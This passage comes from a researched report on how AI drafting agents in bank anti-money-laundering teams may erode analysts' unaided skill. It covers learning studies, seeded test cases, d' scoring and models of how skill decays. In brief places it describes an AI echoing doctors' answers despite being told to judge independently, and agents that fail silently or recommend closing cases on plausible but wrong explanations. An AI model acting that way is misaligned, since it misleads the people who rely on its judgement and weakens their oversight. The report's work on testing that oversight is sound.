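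Part of that gap probably came from the researchers' decision to exclude anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. This removed weak participants who had worked alone but not those who had copied answers from the AI. In the second experiment, the researchers screened everyone with a short test beforehand, and the gap shrank to 71 against 77 percent. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

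People who mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65 percent of the final problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76 percent, about the same as the 77 percent for people who never had the AI. But participants chose how to use the AI, so the two groups may have differed from the start. The 37 people who had the AI but said they had not used it solved 89 percent, well above the group that never had it, although neither group had any help from AI. More able or more determined people may have relied on it less. The screening test showed no significant difference between these groups, but it had only three easy problems.

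*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) avoided this difficulty by randomly assigning the kind of help each student got. In this experiment, nearly 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics with or without an AI tutor, according to *When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on AI and human skills. Unrestricted access to GPT-4 raised practice marks by 48 percent, but those students scored 17 percent lower than the students without AI in a later exam that everyone took without it.

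Another version of the tutor gave hints instead of solutions. It raised practice marks by 127 percent and caused no detectable loss in the exam, according to Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*. The students' ability to work alone did not improve by a similar amount.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 working software developers complete a 35-minute task using a programming library that was new to them. Those with an AI assistant scored about 50 percent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 percent for those without one, and Fan reports that the assistant did not make them significantly faster. Developers who asked the AI for explanations tended to do better on the quiz than those who had it write or fix the code, but the developers chose how to use it, so other differences between them may explain the gap.

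The people in Liu and colleagues' experiments had more likely missed some practice or lost patience than forgotten fractions in a quarter of an hour. Riva and colleagues note that results measured right after the AI is removed may partly reflect motivation or adjustment to the change. But one experiment found a longer-lasting loss. Fan describes a study of 120 people by Barcaui (2025), in which those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later.

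### Novices who did better after using AI

In the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, describes an experiment in which second- and third-year law students read a set of legal materials and summarised the rules in them. Half used Gemini 2.5 Pro for this step. All the students then answered questions and applied the rules to a new situation without AI. Those who had used AI earlier did better, though Schwarcz had expected them to do worse.

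Their summaries had also been better. When the researchers controlled for summary quality, the later advantage disappeared, so AI probably helped by making the rules clearer to students. The researchers had told students to check the AI's summary against the sources and to ask about anything unclear. The students also had at least a year of legal training, and Schwarcz remains wary of letting first-year students use AI too early.

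The experiment took three hours and tested students on the same materials the AI had summarised. Similarly, an analyst who reads a clear and accurate draft about the phone shop may understand the shop better than one who struggles through the records, but may still be unable to work out the next customer's business alone. Schwarcz likewise points out that students forget most of the law they learn, so the aim is to teach them how to learn it, and that the experiment did not measure any long-term effect on that skill.

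At the end, all the students used AI to revise their work, which made the best students' work worse. Schwarcz suspects that they were tired, had only about 20 minutes and accepted changes that made their writing less precise. A capable analyst who reviews drafts at the end of a long shift could make the same mistake.

Contractor and Reyes also found a benefit in *Experimental evidence on the learning impact of generative AI* (2026). Undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay about it, some with access to ordinary AI tools. Fan reports that among the 211 participants, those with access scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on later tests without AI, and most of the gain remained a week later. The essays they then wrote unaided were also better in style and relevance.

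The students with AI spent less time drafting and more time reading and searching for information. This supports the suppliers' argument that people can learn more once AI takes over routine work, but the students benefited because they spent the saved time reading. A junior analyst could also spend it studying a customer's records, unless the bank gave each analyst more cases, as the compliance leaders KPMG interviewed wanted to do.

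Reading a finished draft can teach something. In *Coach not crutch* (2025), people who practised writing cover letters with an AI tool learned more than people who practised alone, but no more than a third group, who were shown an AI-written letter they could not edit. This is evidence against Cline's view that a competent AI draft is worse for learning than no draft at all.

However, cover letters are a favourable case because everything that makes one good is in the text. The phone shop draft left out the card takings, so a junior working from it could have learned to write better but also to accept a bad explanation.

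*Generative AI at work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) followed 5,172 customer-support staff as their company introduced an AI assistant trained on text from its best performers. Riva and colleagues report that staff resolved 15 percent more issues per hour on average, and that the least skilled and experienced resolved 30 percent more. According to Yao, staff who had been using the assistant still handled chats faster during outages than they had before it was introduced. They had apparently learned something from its suggestions.

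But handling a chat quickly is different from judging a case correctly. Support staff can also often see within minutes whether a suggestion has solved the customer's problem, while analysts rarely get feedback so soon.

### What separates harm from benefit

The main results, each compared with people who had not used AI, are:

| Study | People tested | What the AI provided | Later result without AI |
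|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, unrestricted version | School students | Solutions on request | 17% lower in an exam |
| Bastani and colleagues, hint version | School students | Hints | No detectable loss |
| Shen and Tamkin | 52 developers | Code or explanations on request | About 50% against 67%, immediately afterwards |
| Liu and colleagues, second experiment | 585 adults | Answers or hints on request | 71% against 77%, immediately afterwards |
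| Schwarcz and colleagues | Law students | A summary to check and question | Better in the same session |
| Contractor and Reyes | 211 undergraduates | Text or explanations on request | 0.27 standard deviations higher, mostly lasting a week |
| Autor and colleagues, juniors | 24 lawyers | Edits, new text and comments | No average gain after three months |
| Autor and colleagues, seniors | 67 lawyers | Edits, new text and comments | 0.45 standard deviations higher after three months |

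People who used AI for explanations or hints generally did better later than those who used it for answers. In Contractor and Reyes's study, students who had AI explain concepts made larger gains in their later essays, while those who had it write for them lost their early improvement once they worked alone. But only Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned people to get hints or solutions. In the other experiments, people chose how to use AI, and those who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn.

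An experiment with logic puzzles suggests that effort matters more to improvement than the amount of help. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, had 124 adults work out the order of six objects from a set of clues. Some could ask an AI to reveal one object's position, for a small score penalty. People who spent more of their time working alone before asking for help improved more. Once the researchers accounted for that time, the number of requests made no clear difference. The group with the smallest penalty for help improved less than the group with no help, but the difference could easily be chance.

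If people learn through effort, they should learn more when they make the first attempt themselves. Fan describes a trial by Kumar and colleagues (2026) in which 968 people practised expressing empathy while an AI assessed and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations, a much larger gain than in the experiments where AI did part of the task.

Novices can also learn without making the first attempt themselves. The law students in Schwarcz's experiment started from an AI summary and still benefited, perhaps because they had to check and question it. Giving novices too little help can also fail. In another trial that Fan reviews, students who got direct advice on their work had about three times the odds of revising it as students who got only prompts to reflect. Revising work does not necessarily mean learning from it, but beginners may not know what to do with a question such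 as "what else could explain this?"

Prior expertise may determine how much people can learn from a draft. A senior patent lawyer can compare the AI's wording with earlier cases and notice why it is better or worse, while a junior may just accept it. This would explain the result of the patent trial, but it conflicts with the expertise reversal effect, which implies that beginners gain most from guidance. They could both be true if beginners benefit from guidance but not from finished wording. Novices can still learn with AI, as Contractor and Reyes's students did with a subject that was new to them.

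Yao looked for similar differences over a longer period, among 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Yao could not see who used AI, but AI users would probably solve more problems at the first attempt and make fewer quick corrections, so Yao used that pattern as a proxy. After ChatGPT's release, ordinary users who showed more of this pattern improved slightly more slowly, losing about 6 percent of the average gain. Users who had reached elite contests that ban AI showed no significant slowdown.

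Yao's explanation is that these contests admit people who use AI to support their practice and exclude those who use it as a substitute for it. But the change in practice habits did not clearly coincide with the release of either GitHub Copilot or ChatGPT, so some of it may have been unrelated to AI.

The way banks now use drafting agents combines several of the less favourable conditions for learning. The agent gives an answer before the analyst has tried the case, and the analyst may have little experience to judge it. The law students' results suggest that a junior could still learn from such a draft by checking it against the records and questioning its conclusion. Juniors who mostly read and approve drafts would be more like the people who asked for answers to fraction problems.

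### The evidence from banks

Financial crime teams have to rely on these comparisons because there is so little evidence about their own work. Riva and colleagues list 21 main studies, on people including lawyers, programmers, doctors, students and support staff, but none specifically on financial crime analysts or auditors. They did not try to find every study, so they may have missed relevant work.

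Neither of the studies of bank staff described earlier measured the same people's unaided skill before and after they had used AI for a period. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* collected only analysts' comments, and Ogbeide and colleagues tested staff once, without a drafting agent.

Analysts may have more in common with recruiters than with students. Like analysts, recruiters judge people from a file and seldom find out what happened to those they rejected. Yao cites a 2022 study by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a high-quality AI tool paid less attention, deferred to the tool and stopped improving. This matters for banks because their agents are probably better than the older models used in many of the learning experiments, such as GPT-4 in Bastani and colleagues' trial and GPT-4o in Shen and Tamkin's.

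## Measuring a team's unaided skill and how long it will last

A bank has to test its own reviewers to find out whether they are losing skill. Studies of pilots, doctors and lawyers cannot show this, and the bank's ordinary figures, such as cases closed per day, measure the combined work of the analyst and the agent. Fan argues for testing people without the tool, once at the start and again after a period of use, and for including problems unlike the ones they have practised on.

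A record of how often analysts overrule the agent is more useful, but it is hard to interpret. In *Human review*, part of an audit toolkit, the UK's data protection regulator (the ICO) expects organisations to log every override and the reason for it. Suppose a bank's analysts overturned 8 percent of drafts last year and 3 percent this year. The agent may have improved, or the analysts may have stopped checking. To tell which, the bank needs to know how many drafts were wrong, and it can be sure only if it plants the mistakes itself. The ICO lists a similar option, "mystery shopping" exercises that use deliberately misleading information to make sure that human review is meaningful.

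### Naming the error and building the cases

Gan and Gan recommend first specifying which errors reviewers must detect, by when, and what information they would still have without the tool. "Bad drafts" is too vague to score, so a bank could test whether analysts catch drafts that recommend closing a case based on an explanation the bank's own records contradict. AI agents often misjudge evidence they have reported correctly. The bank might give analysts the usual time per case and access to statements, account-opening notes and earlier alerts.

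The bank then needs seeded cases, which are test cases with a known error planted in them, and clean cases for comparison. It could make both from one file. Both versions of the phone shop's case would use the same draft, which attributes the extra cash to a second branch and recommends closing the alert. In the clean version, the records show card takings and spending on parts rising with the cash, and rent going to a second landlord. In the seeded version, card takings and spending on parts are flat, and there is no rent to a second landlord. Because the drafts are identical, an analyst can tell the cases apart only by looking at the records. No analyst should see both versions, since comparing them would give away the answer.

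*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) used a similar design to test AI systems that review scientific papers. The researchers made one clean copy of each paper and three altered copies, each with about four errors graded as subtle, clear or blatant. They kept the number low because real papers seldom contain dozens of mistakes. A bank would probably plant one error per case, but it should also grade how obvious each error is, because a test that everybody passes cannot show a decline in skill.

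Some of the planted errors should be omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran them through several AI systems. The best system caught 71, and all of them together caught 93. The seven they all missed were places where Litvak had deleted information. The phone shop draft has the same kind of flaw, since it never mentions the card takings. People may be better than these systems at noticing what is missing, but a bank can't test this if it plants only wrong totals.

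Each case also needs an agreed answer. Two experienced investigators could work it separately, without seeing an AI draft, and then settle any disagreement. The senior analysts in KYBench seem to have disagreed on about one case in six. Discarding disputed cases would be quicker than resolving them, but it would leave the test too easy. The bank would do well to agree on the answers soon, while it still employs people who learned to investigate by hand.

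Banks that do not want to test investigators on real customers' files could copy a method from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms. *Synthetic Data and Anti-Money Laundering Project Report* (Gosland, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes how the FCA and its partners took anonymised bank data, added laundering patterns defined by specialists, and generated an artificial dataset from the result. Some patterns were made harder to find than others. The dataset is for testing software, but its limits apply equally to tests of people. It contains only known laundering methods, and it will go out of date. Firms might also learn to find the planted patterns without getting better at finding anything else.

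### Testing with and without the agent

Analysts should take the test under more than one condition, with different cases each time. Gan and Gan compare people's results with the tool and without it. In a bank, "without it" could mean two things, because the agent both writes the draft and helps the analyst check it. The following three conditions would separate them:

| What the analyst receives | What the score measures |
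|---|---|
| The draft, the records and the agent to question | Everyday performance |
| The draft and the records | Ability to find a flaw in a finished draft unaided |
| The alert and the records, with no draft | Ability to investigate unaided |

Suppose an analyst regularly notices flat card takings when working from the alert alone, but misses them when a draft offers a second branch as the explanation. That analyst can investigate but is deferring to the draft, which is automation bias. An analyst who misses the flat takings either way lacks the skill or has lost it. The bank would have to respond differently to each problem, but could not tell them apart from a single test with the draft on the screen.

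The bank should run the first round of the test before it starts using the agent. If it already uses the agent, it can still measure changes from now on, but it can't recover the earlier baseline. It could then repeat the test every six or twelve months with new cases, and record how many cases each investigator has worked by hand in between. Without that record, it couldn't tell whether a fall in scores came from lack of practice.

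### Scoring a reviewer

The percentage of correct decisions can be a badly misleading measure of skill when most alerts are innocent. *Theoretical Foundations of δ-margin Majority Voting for Quality Assurance* (Boyarskaya and Ipeirotis, 2021) uses data from a financial institution where 21 junior and 21 senior investigators judged 1,000 money laundering alerts with known answers. The investigators knew the bank was testing them but not which alerts were part of the test. On average, juniors were right 74.7 percent of the time and seniors 84.0 percent.

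Only 19.2 percent of those alerts deserved escalation, so someone who closed every alert unread would have been right 80.8 percent of the time, more often than the average junior. A junior who caught four-fifths of the cases that needed escalating and wrongly flagged about a quarter of the rest could score 74.7 percent, yet would be far more useful to the bank than someone who closed everything.

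A fairer score needs two numbers. The hit rate is the share of wrong cases that the reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound cases flagged by mistake. The sensitivity index, d' (pronounced "d-prime"), combines them:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a percentage into the point on a bell curve below which that percentage of the curve lies, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It is 0 for 50 percent and −1.645 for 5 percent. A reviewer who catches 50 percent of errors with 5 percent false alarms therefore has a d' of 0 − (−1.645), or 1.645.

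The formula assumes that every case arouses some degree of suspicion, and that the reviewer flags those above a certain level. Suspicion about sound cases follows one bell curve, and suspicion about wrong cases follows another of the same width, further up the scale. The distance between their peaks is d'. A more cautious reviewer sets the bar for flagging lower, which raises both rates but leaves the distance unchanged. (If the two curves have different widths, the bank needs a slightly different index.)

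| Reviewer | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags only strong suspicions | 50% | 5% | 1.645 |
| Equally skilled but flags more readily | 78.9% | 20% | 1.645 |
| Flags at random | 66% | 66% | 0 |

The reviewer in the second row has a much higher hit rate than the one in the first, but they are equally good at telling wrong cases from sound ones. The bank staff whom Ogbeide and colleagues tested had results close to those in the bottom row, since they answered yes about equally often whether or not a case had ended in conviction.

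Gan and Gan also use d' to check whether people add anything to a tool. If a person and a tool draw on independent evidence, the square of their combined d' should equal the sum of the squares of their separate d' scores. A reviewer with a d' of 1.645 (squared, 2.71) and a tool with a d' of 2.5 (squared, 6.25) should have a combined square of 8.96, or a d' of about 2.99. At a 5 percent false alarm rate, they should catch 91 percent of errors together, compared with about 80 percent for the tool alone. If analysts using the tool also catch only 80 percent, they may be deferring to it or relying on the same evidence, or it may be giving them only a pass or fail instead of a more informative graded score.

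### How many cases a test needs

Even a test with 100 wrong cases and 100 clean ones leaves a standard error of about 0.25 in d' for the reviewer who catches half the errors. The true d' could easily be anywhere from 1.16 to 2.13. At a 5 percent false alarm rate, that range corresponds to a hit rate between roughly 32 and 68 percent.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the clean cases, because the reviewer flags so few of them. A reviewer who caught exactly half of the errors would score 1.88 if they happened by chance to flag three clean cases, and 1.48 if they flagged seven. Gan and Gan calculate that using 400 clean cases would reduce the standard error to 0.16.

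Even a test with 400 clean cases is too coarse to show skill fading from one test to the next. In Gan and Gan's illustration, someone without specialist training has a squared d' of 0.25, so 2.46 of the reviewer's 2.71 comes from trained skill. If 15 percent of that skill fades in a period, the squared score falls by 0.37. Its standard error is larger than that, at about 0.8 with 100 clean cases and about 0.5 with 400. The reviewer's hit rate would fall from 50 to about 45 percent, a drop too small to distinguish from chance with either test.

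Suppose 12 such analysts each take a different set of 200 cases. After one period without practice, the fall in their average d' would be only slightly larger than its standard error. After four periods, their hit rate would have dropped to about 34 percent, and the fall in d' would be about four times its standard error. A bank could detect a steady decline across a team over several rounds of testing, but one person's change since the last round would be weak evidence of a change in skill.

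At 30 drafts a day, an analyst would need nearly seven working days to get through 200 cases, and much longer to work them by hand. The bank could spread the test out by adding seeded cases to the normal queue. Airports do something similar with threat image projection, in which software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener reacts. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues examined nearly 1.2 million of these images, shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years.

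About 100 planted images per screener were usually enough to give a first indication of who was better at the job, as long as the images were hard enough. A score reliable enough to have consequences for an individual required far more, between 357 and 728 images in six months for the highest standard that Buser and colleagues considered. Screeners who did better on planted images were also more likely to find weapons that auditors tried to smuggle through the checkpoint.

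At that airport, 2.9 percent of bags contained a planted image. At the same rate, an analyst reading 30 drafts a day would see nearly one seeded case a day, or 100 in five to six months. The bank would have to remove these cases before anyone acted on them, and it would also need clean test cases. The airport data did not include false alarms, so Buser and colleagues could not calculate d'.

The airport's experience also suggests how such a programme can go wrong. Screeners' average score rose over the four years, perhaps because they had improved or had come to recognise the pictures. As more of them approached full marks, it became harder to distinguish between them by score. Planted images were also easier to spot than the real weapons the auditors carried.

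A separate test measures what analysts can find when they look for errors, but seeding errors into the normal queue gives a better idea of whether they usually look. People are more likely to miss things that rarely appear, so an analyst who knows that half the cases in a test are wrong will probably search harder than usual.

### A model of how skill runs down

Test scores show how skilled a team is now. To work out how long that skill will last, Gan and Gan built a mathematical model of an organisation whose staff and software both check for errors. It rests on a simple piece of accounting:

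next period's skill = the share of current skill that survives + what practice and training add

In the model, the organisation decides how much practice and training to pay for by weighing their cost against the harm from missed errors. When the software already catches nearly everything, extra human skill catches few additional errors while the software works, so the organisation spends less on maintaining that skill. Managers foresee the resulting loss of skill and accept it.

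Gan and Gan simulated three tools of different quality by running the model with numbers they chose for illustration. The table gives the share of errors detected at a 5 percent false alarm rate after each tool has worked without interruption for a long time and then failed.

| Tool | Routine practice kept | Detection while the tool works | When it first fails | Five periods later | Ten periods later |
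|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

The organisation with the best tool misses fewer than one error in a hundred on a normal day. Its staff miss nearly four in five when the tool first fails, which is not much better than people with no specialist training do. The organisation starts retraining at once and mostly catches up within ten periods.

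Yet the organisation with the best tool misses fewer errors overall: 8.8 percent across good and bad periods, compared with 15.0 percent for the one with the weakest tool. A bank that only wanted to minimise total misses would choose the best tool and accept the bad spells. But a regulator might require it to catch at least half of all errors at all times, even during a failure. In the simulation, meeting that standard with the best tool raises the combined cost of maintaining skill and missing errors by about 15 percent. With either of the two weaker tools, it adds nothing to that cost, because those organisations already have enough skill.

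The result depends on people contributing something while the tool is working. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) presents a related model in which skill matters later as a fallback if the AI fails, and can also help a firm attract workers who are free to change employers. Gan and Gan point out that if people mattered only during failures, a better tool would not by itself make their skill less valuable. Human and automated checks can also reinforce each other when an organisation tolerates very few false alarms and detection is low, so a better tool could make skilled people more valuable.

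### How much skill to hold in reserve

Retraining takes time, so a team that is only just good enough when the agent fails will soon fall short. Gan and Gan give an example in which the team needs a skill level of 1 and loses 10 percent of its skill each period, and new training has no effect until four periods after the failure. A team that starts at exactly 1 falls to 0.90, 0.81 and 0.729 before the training helps. To stay at 1 or above, it has to start at 1/0.9³, or about 1.372.

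Skill here is measured as the amount by which a reviewer's squared d' exceeds an untrained person's, so a bank could apply the same calculation to its own test results. For reviewers to keep catching at least half of all errors at a 5 percent false alarm rate until the new training takes effect, they would need to catch about 60 percent when the agent fails. A lower starting rate would be enough if trainees were already due to finish in the meantime, if working by hand restored some skill, or if the agent came back sooner.

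A bank's team also loses skill when investigators leave. A hypothetical team starts with 12 investigators who all learned the job before agents arrived. If 15 percent of those remaining leave each year, about ten are left after one year, seven after three years and five after five years (12 × 0.85⁵ = 5.3). A bank should use its own turnover figures. If those who stay also lose 10 percent of their skill each year for lack of practice, the team keeps about 26 percent of its original skill after five years, not counting anything that practice or new staff add.

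The bank would presumably replace those who left, so it would still have 12 investigators. Suppose each of the original 12 has a d' of 2 and catches 64 percent of errors at a 5 percent false alarm rate. Each replacement has learned from drafts and has a d' of 1, so they catch only 26 percent at the same rate. The team's average would fall from 64 to about 42 percent in five years even if no individual got worse. Retraining the original investigators would not fix this. A bank should therefore report scores separately for people who joined before and after the agent was introduced, as well as track the same people over time.

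Hiring experienced investigators from other banks would slow the decline. But if most banks introduced agents at about the same time, they would all be competing for a shrinking number of people who had learned to investigate without agents.

### Where the model fits a bank badly

Gan and Gan's main example is a team that reviews software changes with help from an automated checker. If the checker fails, the team still receives the changes and can read them. A drafting agent both writes the case and helps check it, so when it fails, the analysts have no drafts to review. They have to investigate from the start, which takes more time and skill.

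The model measures whether people detect errors, not how quickly they work. An analyst who reviews 30 drafts in an eight-hour day spends 16 minutes on each. If preparing a case by hand adds the 45 minutes that KPMG's interviewees reported, the analyst could finish only about eight. During a long outage, a bank with skilled analysts could still build up a backlog, or do less thorough work to avoid one.

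The agent also chooses which records go in the draft, so an analyst who relies on the draft will miss whatever it leaves out. The model assumes that people and software contribute independent evidence, so it would overestimate how well the two work together in a bank.

A bigger problem is that the agent might fail without anyone noticing. The model's reserve calculation starts only when the organisation recognises that its tool has stopped working. The FCA's *Sanctions systems and controls in our firms* (2026), a review of how financial firms check for people and companies under sanctions, describes both noticed and unnoticed failures. One retail bank's external screening system became unavailable, and thousands of payments queued unscreened because the bank had no effective backup. At a wholesale bank, a broken data feed between two internal systems left a set of transactions unscreened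 for an extended period. Routine monitoring missed the fault, and only a later internal review found it.

A new laundering method could cause a failure that is even harder to notice, because the agent would go on producing fluent drafts and recommending closure while every system appeared to work. Gan and Gan suggest scoring the tool regularly on fresh cases from current work, so that a falling d' reveals the problem. This should work if the agent has become worse at something the bank knows how to test. It would not reveal a method nobody has identified, because nobody could plant that method in a test case or be sure of correctly marking a case that involved it.

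The bank could have investigators work a random sample of current alerts without seeing the agent's drafts, then compare their decisions with the agent's. A growing number of disagreements about one type of customer would be worth investigating, even if nobody yet knew who was right. This requires investigators who can still reach an independent view.

Launderers may also choose when and how to attack to exploit the organisation's weaknesses, whereas model errors occur regardless of them. The reserve would still help if criminals waited for an outage, because it covers a failure that begins at any time, but not if they switched to a method the bank's reviewers had never learned to recognise.

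### Getting by with less human skill

According to Gan and Gan, an organisation may need only a small reserve of human expertise, or none, if a second, independent check can find the errors or if it can safely delay its decisions. An organisation can also accept more false alarms during a failure. In the simulation, when the best tool first fails, raising the false-alarm rate from 5 to 20 percent lifts detection by the organisation using that tool from 21.5 to 50.6 percent. A bank that did this would escalate 150 more of every thousand innocent cases, which might be bearable for a week but probably not for a year.

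A second check helps only to the extent that its mistakes differ from those of the first. In Litvak's test, all the AI systems combined caught 22 more errors than the best one alone but still missed the same seven omissions. A bank that used a second model to check its agent's drafts might likewise catch many more wrong statements but still miss evidence that neither model looked for.

Combining the decisions of several human reviewers improves accuracy less when they tend to make the same mistakes. Boyarskaya and Ipeirotis analyse a rule under which an organisation collects decisions on a case until one answer leads by three votes. If each reviewer is right 75 percent of the time and their mistakes are independent, the final answer should be right about 96 percent of the time. In a simulation where each vote had a 30 percent chance of repeating the one before, this fell to 88 percent, or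 about three times as many wrong answers. Analysts who had all learned from the same agent's drafts might share mistakes even if they never saw one another's decisions.

Using several juniors in place of one senior would also be expensive. Boyarskaya and Ipeirotis calculate that the bank would need an average of about 7.9 junior decisions or 4.4 senior ones per alert to reach at least 98 percent accuracy. Each senior decision costs 50 percent more, but using seniors would still be 17 percent cheaper overall. These figures assume that reviewers make mistakes independently and that each reviewer is as accurate on innocent cases as on suspicious ones.

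When its agent is down, a bank may find it easiest to delay some decisions. It could leave routine alerts open until the agent returns or investigators have time to work them by hand. The 30-day limit for filing a report would let US banks wait out an outage of a few days. Payments that need sanctions screening leave much less time. And a bank would have no reason to delay if its agent had spent the past year recommending that it close alerts about a kind of laundering nobody there had recognised.

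## Keeping junior analysts in practice

Juniors who review an agent's drafts all day will get little practice at investigating unless the bank sets some cases aside for them. The team running this has to choose the cases, decide when juniors see the agent's draft and what help the agent gives, arrange feedback, and decide when each junior gets more or less support. There seems to be no published trial of this with bank investigators, so the evidence comes mainly from medicine and online experiments.

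### Which cases to work without the agent

A junior who starts with only the alert and the bank's records has to frame the question, think of explanations and defend a conclusion in writing. The agent can still fetch any record the junior asks for. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people who oversee AI do the underlying task without it regularly, and suggest rotating them between assisted and unassisted versions of the same work.

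The bank can take practice cases from its closed files or from the live queue:

| | Closed cases | Live alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | Experienced investigators have agreed on one | Nobody knows it yet |
| Feedback | Can come the same day | Comes from a senior, and seldom from the authorities |
| If the junior is wrong | No harm done | A crime may go unreported, or an innocent customer may come under suspicion |
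| Deadline | The trainer sets it | The law sets it if the activity is suspicious |
| Useful output | Practice only | Practice, and one less alert in the queue |

The "known" answer to a closed case is usually only the investigators' agreed view, since the bank rarely learns whether there was a crime. A practice file is also less useful if it holds only the records the original investigator looked up, because the junior then doesn't have to decide what to look for. A junior working on the phone shop case should be able to search everything the bank held on the day of the alert, and nothing that arrived later.

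Beginners should probably start with closed cases, where they can make mistakes safely and learn of them quickly. Once a junior is fairly reliable, live alerts make sense because they contain surprises a trainer would not think of, provided a senior reviews every closure.

Deloitte's *AI Workforce Transformation* recommends regular practice on cases the model got wrong. In its invented example, a bank automates the sorting of alerts and cuts its experienced investigators. Eighteen months later, a mostly junior team closes a complex cross-border case that it should have reported. This is a consultancy's opinion and not evidence, but the advice is sensible if the practice also includes cases the model got right. Juniors who practised only on its mistakes might learn to reject every draft.

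### Whether simulated cases teach judgement

Simulation works best as deliberate practice, in which people repeat a well-defined task at a suitable level of difficulty, with measurement and feedback, until they reach a set standard. *Does Simulation-based Medical Education with Deliberate Practice Yield Better Results* (McGaghie, Issenberg and colleagues, 2011) pooled 14 studies of 633 medical students and doctors in training. Every study favoured this kind of practice, and the overall correlation between the training and skill was 0.71, a large effect. However, four of the studies compared learners only with their own earlier scores, so other training might have produced similar gains.

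Most of these learners practised physical procedures, such as keyhole surgery and inserting catheters. McGaghie and colleagues said it was unknown whether the method suited medical decision-making, the part of medicine most like an investigator's job.

Newer research on diagnosis is more relevant. *Transformation and articulation of clinical data to understand students' clinical reasoning* describes a 2020 study by Choi and colleagues of 87 medical students on a two-week dermatology course. One group spent two hours on written cases with immediate feedback and later averaged 7.5 on a test. Students who had an hour's lecture and an hour in clinic averaged 5.7, and those who spent both hours in clinic averaged 5.6. The test also used written cases, which favoured the group that had practised on them.

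Seeing real patients may not be enough to teach reasoning. According to *Reducing misdiagnoses and cognitive errors using virtual patients and automated feedback*, research suggests that students' reasoning improves less during clinical placements than in the years before them. The 2025 review *How and When Should Clinical Reasoning Be Taught in Undergraduate Medicine* lists mostly gains from simulated and online cases, although one study found no significant differences between approaches to virtual patients. *High-fidelity simulation improves acute pain management competency in final-year medical students* reports a substantial improvement after realistic exercises in which students had to justify their decisions under time pressure. However, it compared the exercises with lectures, which are a weak baseline for teaching a practical skill.

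Professional bodies already sell training of this sort to investigators. ACAMS's *Leading Complex Investigations Certificate* takes learners through an investigation step by step and earns them four training credits. ACAMS also sells *Sector-Specific AML Case Studies* for $275 to members and $375 to others. Its more advanced *Certified AFC Investigator Certification* is for people who already carry out or supervise investigations. ACFCS's *FinCrime Skills Summit*, a 2026 event with live exercises, is mainly for mid-level staff. A bank could borrow case material from such courses. But a credit only shows that someone completed a course, so the bank would still have to test whether that person catches more errors.

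### Deciding before reading the draft

When a case comes with an AI draft, the bank can require juniors to record their own view before they see the draft. This trains them to frame a case and commit to an explanation. A senior can also compare the recorded view with the final decision.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports an early test of this idea. 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was lower. A simulated AI gave advice that was wrong a quarter of the time. Some participants saw the advice and an explanation immediately. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think, in which they had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the advice.

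When the AI picked the wrong ingredient to remove, people who saw its advice immediately followed it 64 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for people using the designs that made them think. The share who found the right ingredient was 8 percent with immediate advice, 27 percent with the other designs, and 49 percent with no AI. Across all the questions, including those the AI got right, making people think brought no significant improvement over showing the advice immediately.

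Participants rated the designs that made them think as more complex. They also liked and trusted them slightly less, but those differences were not statistically significant. People who liked a system more tended to do worse when its advice was wrong, so user satisfaction is a poor guide to which design works. The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so there is no particular reason from this experiment to prefer having people answer first over making them wait 30 seconds. The experiment lasted about 15 minutes and did not test whether participants learned anything.

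Later studies give mixed support. In *First Impressions* (2026), people read customer reviews of a product and an AI summary. The summary influenced their opinions more when they read it first, while the reviews had the same influence in either order. This suggests that junior analysts should look at the records before the agent's conclusion.

However, doctors did no better when they answered before consulting AI. In *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 70 doctors diagnosed written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85 percent and those who answered first scored 82 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the group that saw the analysis first scored 8.9 percentage points higher. The AI alone scored at least as well as either group, so starting from its answer carried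 little risk for the doctors. The risk is greater for junior analysts if their agent misjudges a third of alerts, as the models tested on L1 AML Bench did.

The main argument for deciding first is therefore that it gives juniors practice. In Wu and colleagues' puzzle experiment, people who spent more time working alone improved more. When doctors decided first in Everett and colleagues' study, they needed about a minute longer for a case that otherwise took ten and a half. A junior could write a note giving the most likely explanation, a record that might disprove it, and a provisional decision. At three minutes each, notes for 30 drafts a day would take 90 minutes, almost a fifth of an eight-hour shift, while notes for five drafts would take 15 minutes.

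The agent should not see the junior analyst's note before it writes the draft. Everett and colleagues noticed signs that the AI's analysis was following the doctors' answers, although they had told it to consider the case independently first. If the agent did the same with a junior's note, the junior could mistake its agreement for independent confirmation.

### Whether the agent offers questions or answers

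An agent could also withhold its conclusion and ask the junior analyst questions. This trains people to look for the assumptions in an explanation, and the tutor that gave hints in Bastani and colleagues' school experiment is a reason to try it. But the results may depend on which questions the agent asks.

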